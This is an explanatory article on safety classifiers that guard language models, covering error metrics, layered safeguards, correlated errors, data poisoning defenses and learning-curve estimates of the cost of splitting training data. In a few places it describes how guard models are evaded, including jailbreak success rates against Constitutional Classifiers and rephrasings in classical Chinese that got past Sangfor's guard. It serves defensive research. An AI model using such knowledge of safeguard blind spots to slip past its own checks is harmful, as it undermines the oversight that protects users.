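# Learning curves for fine-tuned harmful-content classifiers and the cost of halving their data

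## Why a safety team might split its training data, and what that costs

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The text may be a social media post, a prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply. A classifier that protects a language model is also called a guard model. Anthropic runs such classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that check for biology requests the company considers dangerous. When one of them flags a request, the system passes that request to a less capable model.

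Developers often make such a classifier by fine-tuning. They take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on texts labeled harmful or harmless. The model predicts a label for each text, and the training program measures how far the prediction is from the assigned label and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to bring the two closer. Anything the model learns in this step about what counts as harmful comes from these examples, including the mislabeled ones. The finished classifier gives each new text a harm score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold that the developers choose.

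The security company Sangfor put a guard model of this kind into production in March 2026. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), Sangfor started from Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained it on about 200,000 records in two languages. Sangfor's defensive security staff made most of the records to clients' requirements, and the rest came from public safety benchmarks.

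### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier can miss a harmful item, or it can flag a harmless one. Suppose that 1,000 items pass through, 100 of them harmful, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it doesn't flag, 20%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 98, or about 82%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, 18 of 900, or 2%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged items that are harmless, since both count the same 18 items, but the false-positive rate divides them by the 900 harmless items rather than the 98 flagged ones.

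Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). In the table, F1 is about 81%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Flagging all 1,000 of these items would give perfect recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 18%.

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, 10% in the table. Precision depends heavily on it. If only 10 items in 1,000 were harmful, the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 8 of them and raise about 20 false alarms, so precision would drop to roughly 29%.

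Developers can reduce either false alarms or missed harmful requests by moving the classifier's threshold, but only by increasing the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a better classifier, which often means better training data. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define its biology classifier's scope, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

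### Two layers over the same traffic

The classifier in the table lets a fifth of the harmful items through, and the usual answer is to add another safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a stack of safeguards that combines refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse. This section considers a simpler case, in which two safety classifiers, or layers, check the same traffic. The system blocks an item if either layer flags it, so a harmful item gets through only when both miss it.

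*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system built at Anthropic. The team fine-tuned one language model to judge prompts and another to judge replies, and either could block. In a sample of prompts written by hired attackers, about 14% succeeded against a model with only its own refusal training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The two classifiers read different text, which should help them fail on different occasions, but both learned from examples that language models had generated from a single set of written rules.

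How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same items as the first. Suppose two layers each have the figures in the table, and the system flags an item if either layer does. If both miss the same 20 harmful items, the second layer catches nothing extra. If their misses are unrelated, it catches 80% of what the first lets through, and only 4 items get past. The system raises 18 false alarms if the two layers flag the same harmless items, and about 36 if their false alarms are unrelated. Two layers that err independently therefore reach 96% recall at about 73% precision, compared with 80% and 82% for two that make identical errors. Independence is worth having under this rule, but it adds false alarms even before the team divides its data.

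In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) draw on older research on ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs a system combines. Combining models helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who recommend stacking safeguards around language models have mostly assumed this condition holds because the safeguards look different from one another. In the textbook ensemble, the models learn from overlapping samples of one dataset, and their errors are correlated because they share data.

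### Shared examples, shared mistakes

A training set is a sample, so some of its patterns are due to chance. A rare kind of threat may appear in it only four times, always in the same phrasing, and a classifier trained on those examples may miss the threat when it is worded differently. A second layer trained on the same examples will probably miss the same threats.

Wrong labels do similar damage. Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, contains fragments of conversation such as "Are you doing well today?" labeled unsafe, because the annotators judged the whole conversation but the dataset kept only the fragment. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model of that name, lists several of these fragments among the model's apparent errors on Aegis 2.0, along with prompts whose safe label is open to dispute. A classifier trained on labels like these tends to misjudge similar texts, and two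 layers trained on the same wrong labels tend to make the same mistakes.

The obvious remedy is a disjoint split, in which the team shuffles its labeled examples and trains each layer on a different half. A harmful text mislabeled as harmless can then affect the training of only one layer, and the other may still catch similar texts.

Research on data poisoning, where an attacker plants corrupted examples in a training set, formalizes the same idea. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses a fixed rule to assign each example to one of several partitions, trains a classifier on each partition, and takes a majority vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that each example can affect only a bounded number of classifiers, so an attacker has to corrupt many examples to overturn a clear majority. Two layers under an either-flag rule get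 about half of this protection. If a bad example teaches one layer to miss harmful text, the other can still catch it, but if it teaches one layer to flag harmless text, the other cannot stop the system from blocking it.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether splitting the data separates models' mistakes. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained small groups of models to make different predictions about the same people. In one condition, every model in a group learned from the same n people; in the other, each learned from a different set of n people. They then counted how often all the models failed the same person, relative to what the models' separate error rates would imply. Shared data generally produced more of these joint failures, though in some runs the models trained on separate data failed together as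 much or more. The difference between the two conditions shrank as the training sets grew.

That is decent support for the split, but the experiment used simple models on tables of personal data, not language models reading text. Each disjoint model also still had its full n examples, so the comparison shows the benefit of separate data but not the loss from dividing a fixed supply. The convergence is a more awkward problem, because two large random halves of one dataset are statistically almost the same, and layers trained on them will tend to learn the same things. If there is enough data for half to be nearly as good as all of it, splitting it may leave the two layers nearly as alike as before.

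A random split can't prevent mistakes caused by a gap in the whole pool of examples, because both halves will have the same gap. Between April and June 2026, a number of threats got past Sangfor's guard model, including harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese and requests for help with gambling, a category the model had not covered before. A skew that runs through the whole pool will also appear in both halves. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a common weakness in guard models trained on two public datasets with the same labeling imbalance, and much less of it in guards trained on data that other developers had built differently. Similarly, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that pairs of models made less correlated errors the more their training differed. Errors differed most between models trained on different datasets, which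 is a bigger change than training on two halves of one dataset.

The layers may also share a pretrained model, which splitting the fine-tuning data does not change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often gave the same wrong answer, and did so more often when they shared a base architecture.

### The price of half the examples

If a team splits n labeled examples evenly between two layers, with no overlap, each layer has n/2 to learn from. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, a mathematical treatment of combined classifiers, describes the trade-off. Training the classifiers on subsets makes their errors less correlated, but each one sees less data and can perform worse, which can cancel the gain.

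Training sets vary so widely in size that it is hard to guess from size alone how much worse a classifier will be with half its data. Among the guard models that *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, compares, Google's ShieldGemma was trained on 10,500 examples, Meta's first Llama Guard on 13,997, WildGuard on 86,759, NemotronGuard on 514,617, and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million. Halving the data would leave ShieldGemma with 5,250 examples and YuFeng-XGuard with 1.4 million, and there is no reason to expect it to hurt both models equally.

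The standard tool for the question is the learning curve, which plots a classifier's error on unseen items against its number of training examples. Some researchers plot a score such as F1 instead, so the curve rises. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) draws on experiments in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, and divides the curve into three regions.

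At the far left of the curve, the model has too little data to learn from and does about as well as guessing. In the image experiments, which had 1,000 categories, this lasted until the models had roughly 25 pictures of each. Error then falls steadily over a long stretch, following a power law, which means that each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error that more data can still remove. Finally, the curve flattens toward a level that more data of the same kind will not lower, partly because some texts are ambiguous and some training or test examples are mislabeled. In 2017 this flat region was still partly a prediction, because the experiments had reached it only on toy problems.

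Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, describe much the same shape for text classifiers, with quick gains at first, then slower ones, then a plateau. They also found that, on four standard text-classification tasks, a curve fitted to results from the first 10% of the data predicted accuracy at much larger sizes to within about 0.9 percentage points.

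Near the left edge of this curve, halving the data can reduce a layer's accuracy to chance. On the slope it lowers accuracy by a predictable amount, and on the flat part it has almost no effect. Whether a safety team can accept a disjoint split therefore depends on where today's classifiers lie on the curve, which determines how close a layer trained on half the examples comes to one trained on all of them.

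Early evidence is mixed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that LeanGuard, a compact guard model, reached an F1 of 81.43 with a quarter of its training corpus, while GuardReasoner-1B, a larger model, scored 82.05 with all of it. Because the models differ, the 0.6-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the missing data, but it would be surprising if LeanGuard's F1 were still rising steeply with more data. Sharma and colleagues, however, trained classifiers on subsets of their data and saw substantial gains as the subsets grew. They used a harder test than F1 on a standard benchmark, measuring how many unfamiliar attacks a classifier catches without raising its false-positive rate. More data could therefore still improve a classifier on one of these measures after its score on the other has levelled off.

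## The power law and the effect of halving the data

The formula for the sloping stretch of the learning curve is short:

E(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

E(n) is a classifier's error on unseen items after training on n examples. As n grows, the reducible error, a·n^(−b), shrinks toward zero and the curve flattens toward the error floor, c. The exponent b sets how fast the reducible error shrinks. The constant a sets its scale and equals the reducible error at n = 1, but the formula fails for training sets that small, so a has no practical meaning on its own. A team that scores its classifier by F1 can use 1 − F1 as the error.

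If the team subtracts c from each measured error and plots the results on logarithmic axes, a power law appears as a straight line with slope −b. Researchers have reported such lines many times. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists examples from 2015 onward, and *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to predict the loss of fine-tuned language models. Loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and it falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. The formula describes measured errors but does not explain them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that such a scaling law may summarize behavior without giving a complete causal mechanism. A team has to train some models to find b for its task.

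### The halving factor

To find the error of a layer trained on half the data, replace n with n/2:

E(n/2) = c + a·(n/2)^(−b) = c + 2^b·a·n^(−b)

Halving the data leaves the floor where it was and multiplies the reducible error by 2^b, the halving factor. The increase in error is therefore

E(n/2) − E(n) = (2^b − 1)·a·n^(−b)

With k layers on k separate shares of the data, the same substitution gives a factor of k^b. The last column of the table gives the multiple of the current amount of data needed to halve the reducible error.

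| Exponent b | Two layers (2^b) | Three layers (3^b) | Four layers (4^b) | Data needed to halve reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | about 20,000× |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1,024× |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 32× |
| 0.35 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 7.2× |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 4× |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 2.64 | 2.7× |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2× |

With a larger exponent, halving the data raises the reducible error by a larger proportion, but there is also less reducible error left to raise. Suppose two classifiers each have 40 percentage points of reducible error at 100 examples, one with b = 0.1 and one with b = 0.5. At 100,000 examples, the classifier with the smaller exponent still has about 20 points, and halving its data adds 1.4 points. The classifier with the larger exponent has only 1.3 points left, and halving its data adds 0.5. A split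 therefore adds more error on a steep curve than on a shallow one when data is scarce, but less when data is plentiful.

The effect of halving the data depends on the floor as well as the exponent. Suppose a classifier trained on 20,000 examples mislabels 10% of unseen items, and b is 0.5. If the floor is zero, all 10 points are reducible, and halving the data raises the error by 4.1 points, to 14.1%. If the floor is 6%, only 4 points are reducible. Halving the data increases those to 5.7, so the total error rises by only 1.7 points, to 11.7%.

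### Exponents measured for deep networks

In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) give two ranges for the power-law exponent of deep networks: about 0.07 to 0.35 from one body of work and 0.3 to 0.7 from another. Halving the data adds 5% to the reducible error at an exponent of 0.07 and 62% at 0.7. This spread is too wide to use without checking the experiments behind it.

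The lower range comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. The researchers shuffled each training set, cut it into subsets that roughly doubled in size, and looked for the best network at each size, so the network could grow with the data. The higher range comes from *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, in which Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) kept the network fixed along each curve. They used image classifiers, most of them pretrained on one image dataset and fine-tuned on another. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) measured another image task, in which a network had to distinguish nine crops and weeds.

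| Source | Task | Floor in the fit? | Exponent b | Halving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* | Predicting the next word | No | 0.066 | 1.05 |
| Same | Translation, best network at each size | No | 0.128 | 1.09 |
| Same | Translation, fixed network | Yes | 0.30 to 0.36 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Same | Speech recognition | No | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| Same | Images, best guess wrong | No | 0.31 | 1.24 |
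| Same | Images, right answer not in top five guesses | No | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| Hoiem and colleagues | Images, fine-tuned after pretraining on labeled pictures (CIFAR-100 tests) | Yes | 0.24 to 0.73 | 1.18 to 1.66 |
| Beck and colleagues | Plant photographs | No | 0.62 | 1.54 |

Part of the gap between the two published ranges probably comes from how the curves were fitted. Most of the low exponents come from curves fitted without a floor. When the experimenters fitted translation networks of fixed size and allowed a floor, the exponent was 0.30 or 0.36, compared with 0.128 when they changed the network along with the amount of data. The floor, the changing network, or both could explain that difference. A safety team that fine-tunes one pretrained model on half its examples is closer to the fixed-network case, which suggests that the higher exponents apply.

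Hoiem and colleagues estimated their exponents with a method that slightly favors values near 0.5, because learning theory usually predicts that value. Across all their experiments, including those in which they trained only the network's last layer, the exponents ranged from 0.21 to 0.84.

The exponent b also depends on the error measure. In the image experiments of *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, the same kind of network had an exponent of 0.31 when an error meant that its best guess was wrong, and 0.49 when an error meant that the correct label was not among its top five guesses. An exponent measured on accuracy may therefore be wrong for recall.

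None of these tasks is text classification, and the measurements are all several years old. Work on fine-tuned language models is more relevant to harmful-content classifiers. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization, using up to 20 million examples. Loss followed a power law with a floor, and the exponent was often much larger when they updated the whole model than when they trained only a small set of added parameters.

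Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, found a complication at the small end. They fine-tuned 30 language models on subsets that ran from 200 examples to about 1.6 million, doubling each time. With few examples the curve was flatter than a power law allows, and it steepened as the data grew. Their explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model something about the task, so the first few hundred examples add little. They put this head start into the formula as a constant, D:

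E(n) = c + B/(D + n^b)

Here B corresponds to a. The halving factor becomes (D + n^b)/(D + (n/2)^b), which is close to 1 while n^b is much smaller than D and approaches 2^b once n^b is much larger. If n^b equals D and b is 0.5, the factor is 1.17 instead of 1.41. Splitting a small training set can therefore have little effect because the model has not yet learned much from it, so a factor near 1 does not show that either layer performs well.

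The corrected formula reduced the average fitting error from 0.036 to 0.007 on a logarithmic scale. For the largest of the 30 models, with 6.7 billion parameters, the ordinary power law fit the data nearly as well on all three tasks. The flat start may therefore matter less for large guard models than for small ones, though Lin and colleagues measured loss on generated text, not accuracy in labelling content as harmful or harmless.

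### Fitting a curve to training runs

Fitting a learning curve requires training several models. In their main experiments, Hoiem and colleagues took 400 pictures from each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a standard image collection. They trained one model on all the pictures, two on separate halves, four on separate quarters, eight on eighths and sixteen on sixteenths. They then found the values of a, b and c that brought the formula closest to the measured errors, giving less weight to the noisier measurements. To check the fit, they left out one size at a time and predicted its error from the others. The predictions were typically off by about 1 percentage point, and by 0.85 points when the largest size was left out.

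They suggest that four models, trained on the full set, a half, a quarter and an eighth of the data, may be enough for a routine evaluation. This is convenient for a safety team, since the full-set and half-set models are the two it wants to compare.

Viering and Loog recommend retuning the training settings for each dataset size, because the best settings for 20,000 examples may be poor for 2,500. They also recommend judging a fit on sizes left out of the fitting and, for most real problems, allowing a nonzero error floor. The common shortcut of drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the errors works only when the floor is zero. Beck and colleagues found that, even without a floor, exponents fitted to the logarithms differed by up to 8% from those fitted to the errors directly.

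The floor is the least reliable number in a fit. Hoiem and colleagues report two fits for a network pretrained on unlabeled images. With the exponent free, they got b = 0.30 and a floor of 0.1%. When they fixed the exponent at 0.5 and fitted only the three largest training set sizes, the floor was 10.1%. For another network, the free fit gave a floor of −5.6%, which is impossible for an error rate. A low floor with a small exponent can produce almost the same curve over the measured sizes as a high floor with a large exponent, and the two curves differ clearly only at much larger sizes.

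The estimated increase in error from halving the data depends on the measured part of the curve. For the network whose two fits gave floors of 0.1% and 10.1%, cutting the data from 400 pictures per category to 200 raises the error by an estimated 4.3 and 4.4 points, respectively. The floor also cancels out of E(n/2) − E(n), so a team can fit that difference alone. *Predictable Scale* (2025) does this for large language models and finds that the gap in loss between two data sizes in a fixed ratio also follows a power law.

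### What goes wrong without a floor

Some studies fit a·n^(−b) without the floor term c. Omitting c lowers the fitted b, which makes the error floor look like slow learning.

The classifier from the earlier example, with a floor of 6% and b = 0.5, shows the size of the mistake. Its error is 22% at 1,250 examples, 17.3% at 2,500, 14% at 5,000, 11.7% at 10,000 and 10% at 20,000. A straight line fits these five points fairly well on log-log axes, but its exponent is 0.28 instead of 0.5. The table compares the true increase in error from halving the data with the increase predicted by that line.

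| Training examples before halving | True error | True cost of halving | Cost according to the fit with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 17.3% | 4.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 20,000 | 10.0% | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 320,000 | 7.0% | 0.4 points | 1.0 point |

The power-law fit underestimates how much halving the data raises error for small training sets and overestimates it for large ones. At 320,000 examples it overstates the increase more than twofold, and it predicts an error of 4.4%, which is below the floor. A team with a large dataset could therefore reject a split that would have barely raised its error.

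A worse mistake is to take an exponent from a study whose fitted curve included an error floor and apply it to the whole error. In this example, that means multiplying all 10 points by 1.41, which gives an increase of 4.1 points when the actual increase is 1.7.

Chang and colleagues found a version of the problem in real text, using movie reviews labeled positive or negative. They fitted several formulas to results from 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the training data. One formula, accuracy = a·n^b, has no ceiling, so its predicted accuracy can exceed 100%. (They call it exponential, but it is a power law.) Its predictions were off by 4.2 points on average. A power law with a ceiling, which they call the inverse power law, was off by 0.8 points, or 0.4 when they gave the larger training sets more weight. A four-parameter formula, accuracy = a − (b·n + c)^(−d), did no better than 0.8.

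Chang and colleagues combined all three formulas, which brought their predictions from a tenth of the data to within about 0.9 points. That is accurate enough for planning a labeling budget but rather coarse for estimating the effect of a split, since halving the data in the example above loses only 1.7 points. They also used fitted curves to find the size at which further gains would become negligible. Across the four tasks, the predicted accuracy at that size differed from the accuracy with all the data by 2.4 to 5.6 points, so teams have reason to be cautious about concluding from a fit that their curve has flattened. The classifiers were small six-layer networks, and the paper describes no pretraining, so fine-tuned language models may be easier or harder to predict.

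A team that already owns n labeled examples can avoid extrapolation. The half-sized training set lies inside the range that it can measure.

### When the curve is not a power law

On an exponential curve, E(n) = c + a·exp(−b·n), halving the data multiplies the reducible error by exp(b·n/2). Unlike the power-law factor, this one grows with the dataset. If the full dataset cuts the reducible error tenfold, from 40 points to 4, half the data would cut it only by a factor of √10, to 12.6 points. Halving therefore more than triples the reducible error, whereas a power law with b = 0.5 would multiply it by 1.41. Later on the curve, the reducible error is so close to zero that even a large factor adds little error.

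The choice of formula therefore matters, and the evidence is more mixed than the popularity of the power law suggests. Viering and Loog describe a comparison on 121 datasets in which an exponential with a floor gave the closest fit on 64 and a power law with a floor on 13. That comparison used decision trees and did not test predictions at new training-set sizes. In another comparison, of decision trees and logistic regression, the power law with a floor extrapolated best overall. For deep networks the results mostly favor power laws, in some cases over several orders of magnitude of data. But Viering and Loog criticize the researchers for seldom testing a rival formula or reporting how good the fit was, and call the power law only "a good candidate."

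Some curves fit no smooth formula, because the error rises as the data grows. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built a database of learning curves for 28 kinds of learner on 265 datasets, training each learner 25 times at each size. On a curated group of 72 datasets, about 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point or broke the rule of diminishing returns. The estimate from an earlier version of the database, with fewer sizes per curve, was 8%. The test could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, so the true share may be lower than 14%, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

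About 2% of the curves for decision trees were ill-behaved, compared with 28% for a simple neural network. The typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times larger on curves that went up somewhere than on curves that only went down.

For a team that wants to split its data, the kind of misbehavior matters:

- On a curve with a peak, the error falls, rises for a while and falls again. If the full dataset happens to sit on the peak, half of it gives a better classifier.
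- On a dipping curve, the error eventually rises and does not recover. Half the data can again be better than all of it.
- At a phase transition, the error drops suddenly at some size. If that size lies between n/2 and n, halving costs far more than any smooth formula predicts.

Probably little of this carries over to safety classifiers, though that is uncertain. Yan and colleagues used tabular data and mostly default settings, and rescaling the inputs, a routine step, largely fixed the problem in the neural networks. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* likewise treats a departure from the power law as a sign that the training needs better tuning, and reports that such tuning often closed much of the gap.

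According to Viering and Loog, dipping requires both a model that cannot represent the right answer and a training objective that differs from the measure used in testing. Safety classifiers routinely meet the second condition, because training minimizes a loss over all examples while the team cares about recall at a low false-positive rate.

The safest way to estimate the effect of halving the data is to train the classifier on all of it, train it again on a random half, and compare the two on the same test items. A single comparison can mislead because the learning curve is an average over many possible training sets, and any one half may be unusually good or bad. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance between runs as a fixed part, due to random starting points and training, plus a part that doubles when the training set halves. Repeating the comparison over several random splits averages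 out much of that noise, though it requires a few more training runs.

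## What makes the curve steep or flat

The exponents measured for deep networks range from about 0.07 to 0.84. Differences in fitting account for some of that spread, but the task and the model also matter. A task has a flatter curve when much of its error comes from rare kinds of cases. Pretraining can flatten the early part of the curve because it covers some of what the model would otherwise learn from the first examples.

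### Rare kinds of case

In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter looked for the simplest learner that could produce a power law and settled on one that only memorizes. Each item belongs to one of many kinds, and kind k makes up a share p_k of all items. The learner gets a kind wrong until it has seen one example of it, and right from then on.

The chance that n training examples include none of kind k is (1 − p_k)^n. The chance that the next item is of kind k is p_k. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives the error:

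E(n) = Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^n

Suppose first that there are K equally common kinds. Every p_k is then 1/K, and the sum becomes (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K), so the curve is exponential. With 1,000 kinds, the error is 8.2% after 2,500 examples, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. Halving the data from 5,000 examples multiplies the error by about 12, while halving it from 10,000 multiplies the error by about 150 but adds less than one percentage point.

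Real data is seldom so even. In English text the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. Data is called Zipf-distributed when frequency falls as a power of rank like this:

p_k ∝ k^(−(1+β)), with β > 0

A small β means that rare kinds make up more of the data. The power law for the error follows in three steps:

1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every kind whose share is well above 1/n, and few of those whose share is well below it. The border lies at the rank k* where p_k is about 1/n. Since p_k falls as k^(−(1+β)), k* grows as n^(1/(1+β)).
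2. The error is roughly the combined share of all kinds beyond the border. Adding up k^(−(1+β)) from k* onward gives a total proportional to k*^(−β).
3. Substituting the value of k* gives an error proportional to n^(−β/(1+β)).

The exponent b of the learning curve is therefore β/(1+β). It is always below 1, and it approaches zero as β does.

When β = 1, the shares are 0.61/k², so the most common kind makes up 61% of items, the second 15% and the third 7%. The exponent is 1/2. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives a short proof that includes the constant, which makes the error here about 0.69/√n. (Hutter scales the frequencies differently and gets a constant of 0.886.) Halving the data from 10,000 examples to 5,000 moves the border from near the 78th kind to near the 55th and raises the error from 0.69% to 0.98%. The learner loses roughly the kinds ranked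 55 to 78, each of which makes up only one or two items in 10,000.

The same formula gives the error for other values of β:

| β | Share of items in the ten most common kinds | Exponent β/(1+β) | Error with 10,000 examples | Error with 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.09 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.33 | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 94% | 0.50 | 0.69% | 0.98% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.67 | 0.09% | 0.15% |

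The flattest curve loses the most percentage points when the data is halved. A curve can be flat because the classifier has nearly finished learning or because the remaining cases are so rare that even thousands more examples would include few of them.

### What this suggests about harmful content

Hutter and Novikov don't discuss harmful content, so applying the model to it is a guess, though a reasonable one. Some harmful content, such as insults in everyday wording, is common, but there are also a great many rare topics and disguises, such as the harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese that got past Sangfor's guard model. If the frequencies of harmful content roughly follow Zipf's law, a classifier's miss rate should fall as a power law and keep falling slowly for a long time.

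An average over all harmful items would hide most of the damage from halving the data. In the example with β = 1, halving 10,000 examples raises the overall error by only 0.3 points. But for a kind that makes up one item in 10,000, it raises the learner's probability of failure from 37% to 61%. The damage would be barely visible on a test set of mostly common kinds but clear on a test of unusual attacks. This may partly explain why LeanGuard scored well on standard benchmarks with a quarter of its data, while Sharma and colleagues' classifiers kept catching more unfamiliar attacks as their training sets grew.

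Suppose that, in this model, each of two layers treats any kind of content it hasn't seen as harmless. If the layers are trained on separate halves of the data, together they have seen every kind in the full dataset, so under the either-flag rule the pair misses only what a single classifier trained on everything would miss. Each layer's own miss rate rises by 41% in the example, but the pair's miss rate is the same as if both layers had all the data. Real classifiers are unlikely to do this well, because they usually need several examples of a kind, and a split can leave both layers with too few.

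### What the toy model leaves out

The model's largest omission is generalization. A classifier that learns to recognize threats in one wording will often recognize them in another, whereas the memorizing learner treats every kind as unrelated to the rest. Rare kinds should therefore take less data to learn than the model implies. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* includes this effect in its estimates for fine-tuning on several domains at once. It counts examples from other domains as a smaller number of examples from the target domain. Examples of one category of harm might help with another in the same way.

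The model also assumes perfect labels. Hutter shows that when labels are noisy, the error has a floor plus a term that shrinks as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), depending on the loss, and the power law from the rare kinds remains. The model also assumes that the list of kinds is infinite. Hutter tested it on the first 20,469 words of a book, where the list is finite. A power law fit the learning curve reasonably well for a while, but with more data the error fell faster than the fit. Finally, the model assumes that training examples arrive in the same proportions as the traffic, but a safety team can make its curve steeper by searching for rare attacks.

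Novikov concludes from this kind of model that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur, and only secondarily the learner. The formula β/(1+β) had already appeared in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work, which gives the idea some support. But the learner's effect cannot be minor in fine-tuning, because Zhang and colleagues' exponents depended on whether they updated the whole model. Novikov also shows that different mechanisms produce the same curve, so a power law in a team's measurements is not evidence that rare cases caused it.

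### Exponents from the statistics of language

Hutter's β is an assumption about the data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead measured two properties of real text and used them to predict an exponent without fitting any parameters. Their theory is about language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it.

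One of the properties is how much a longer context helps. As a model takes more preceding tokens into account, its uncertainty about the next one falls toward a minimum, and the part above the minimum shrinks as t^(−γ), where t is the number of preceding tokens. The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance between them. It shrinks as t^(−δ). (The paper calls this exponent β, which is already in use here.)

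A model can only learn to use a link that stands out from chance patterns in its training data. In a sample of n tokens, chance patterns have a strength of about n^(−1/2), so the model can use links up to the distance t* at which t*^(−δ) equals n^(−1/2). That makes t* proportional to n^(1/(2δ)). The reducible loss is then about t*^(−γ), which gives

b = γ/(2δ)

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and δ is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and δ is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on both collections, and the measured curves matched the predictions. Halving the TinyStories data shortens the context a model can use by about a third and raises its reducible loss by 14%.

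This is stronger evidence than the toy model offers, because the prediction could have failed. It also helps explain why curves for next-word prediction are so shallow. It doesn't give an exponent for a safety classifier, which has to produce one label for a whole text and usually starts from a pretrained model. The theory also assumes that the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, and the researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. A power law doesn't require rare cases, either. The paper cites experiments on random walks in graphs that produced a power law from data with no power-law structure.

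### Pretraining as extra examples

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, proposed measuring the benefit of pretraining in units of data. They trained some models on Python code alone, and others on English text first and Python afterward. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much more Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss, and called this amount the effective data transferred. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it was about 1,000 times the fine-tuning set, or some 300 million characters.

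The simplest version of the idea treats pretraining as worth a fixed number of examples, m. The reducible error is then a·(n + m)^(−b), and halving the fine-tuning data multiplies it by

((n + m)/(n/2 + m))^b

This factor is close to 1 when n is much smaller than m and approaches 2^b when n is much larger than m. The table uses m = 10,000, b = 0.5 and a reducible error of 20 points before any fine-tuning.

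| Fine-tuning examples n | Reducible error with n | Reducible error with n/2 | Points added | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 0.4 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 14.1 | 16.3 | 2.2 | 1.15 |
| 30,000 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 1.26 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 1.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.41 |

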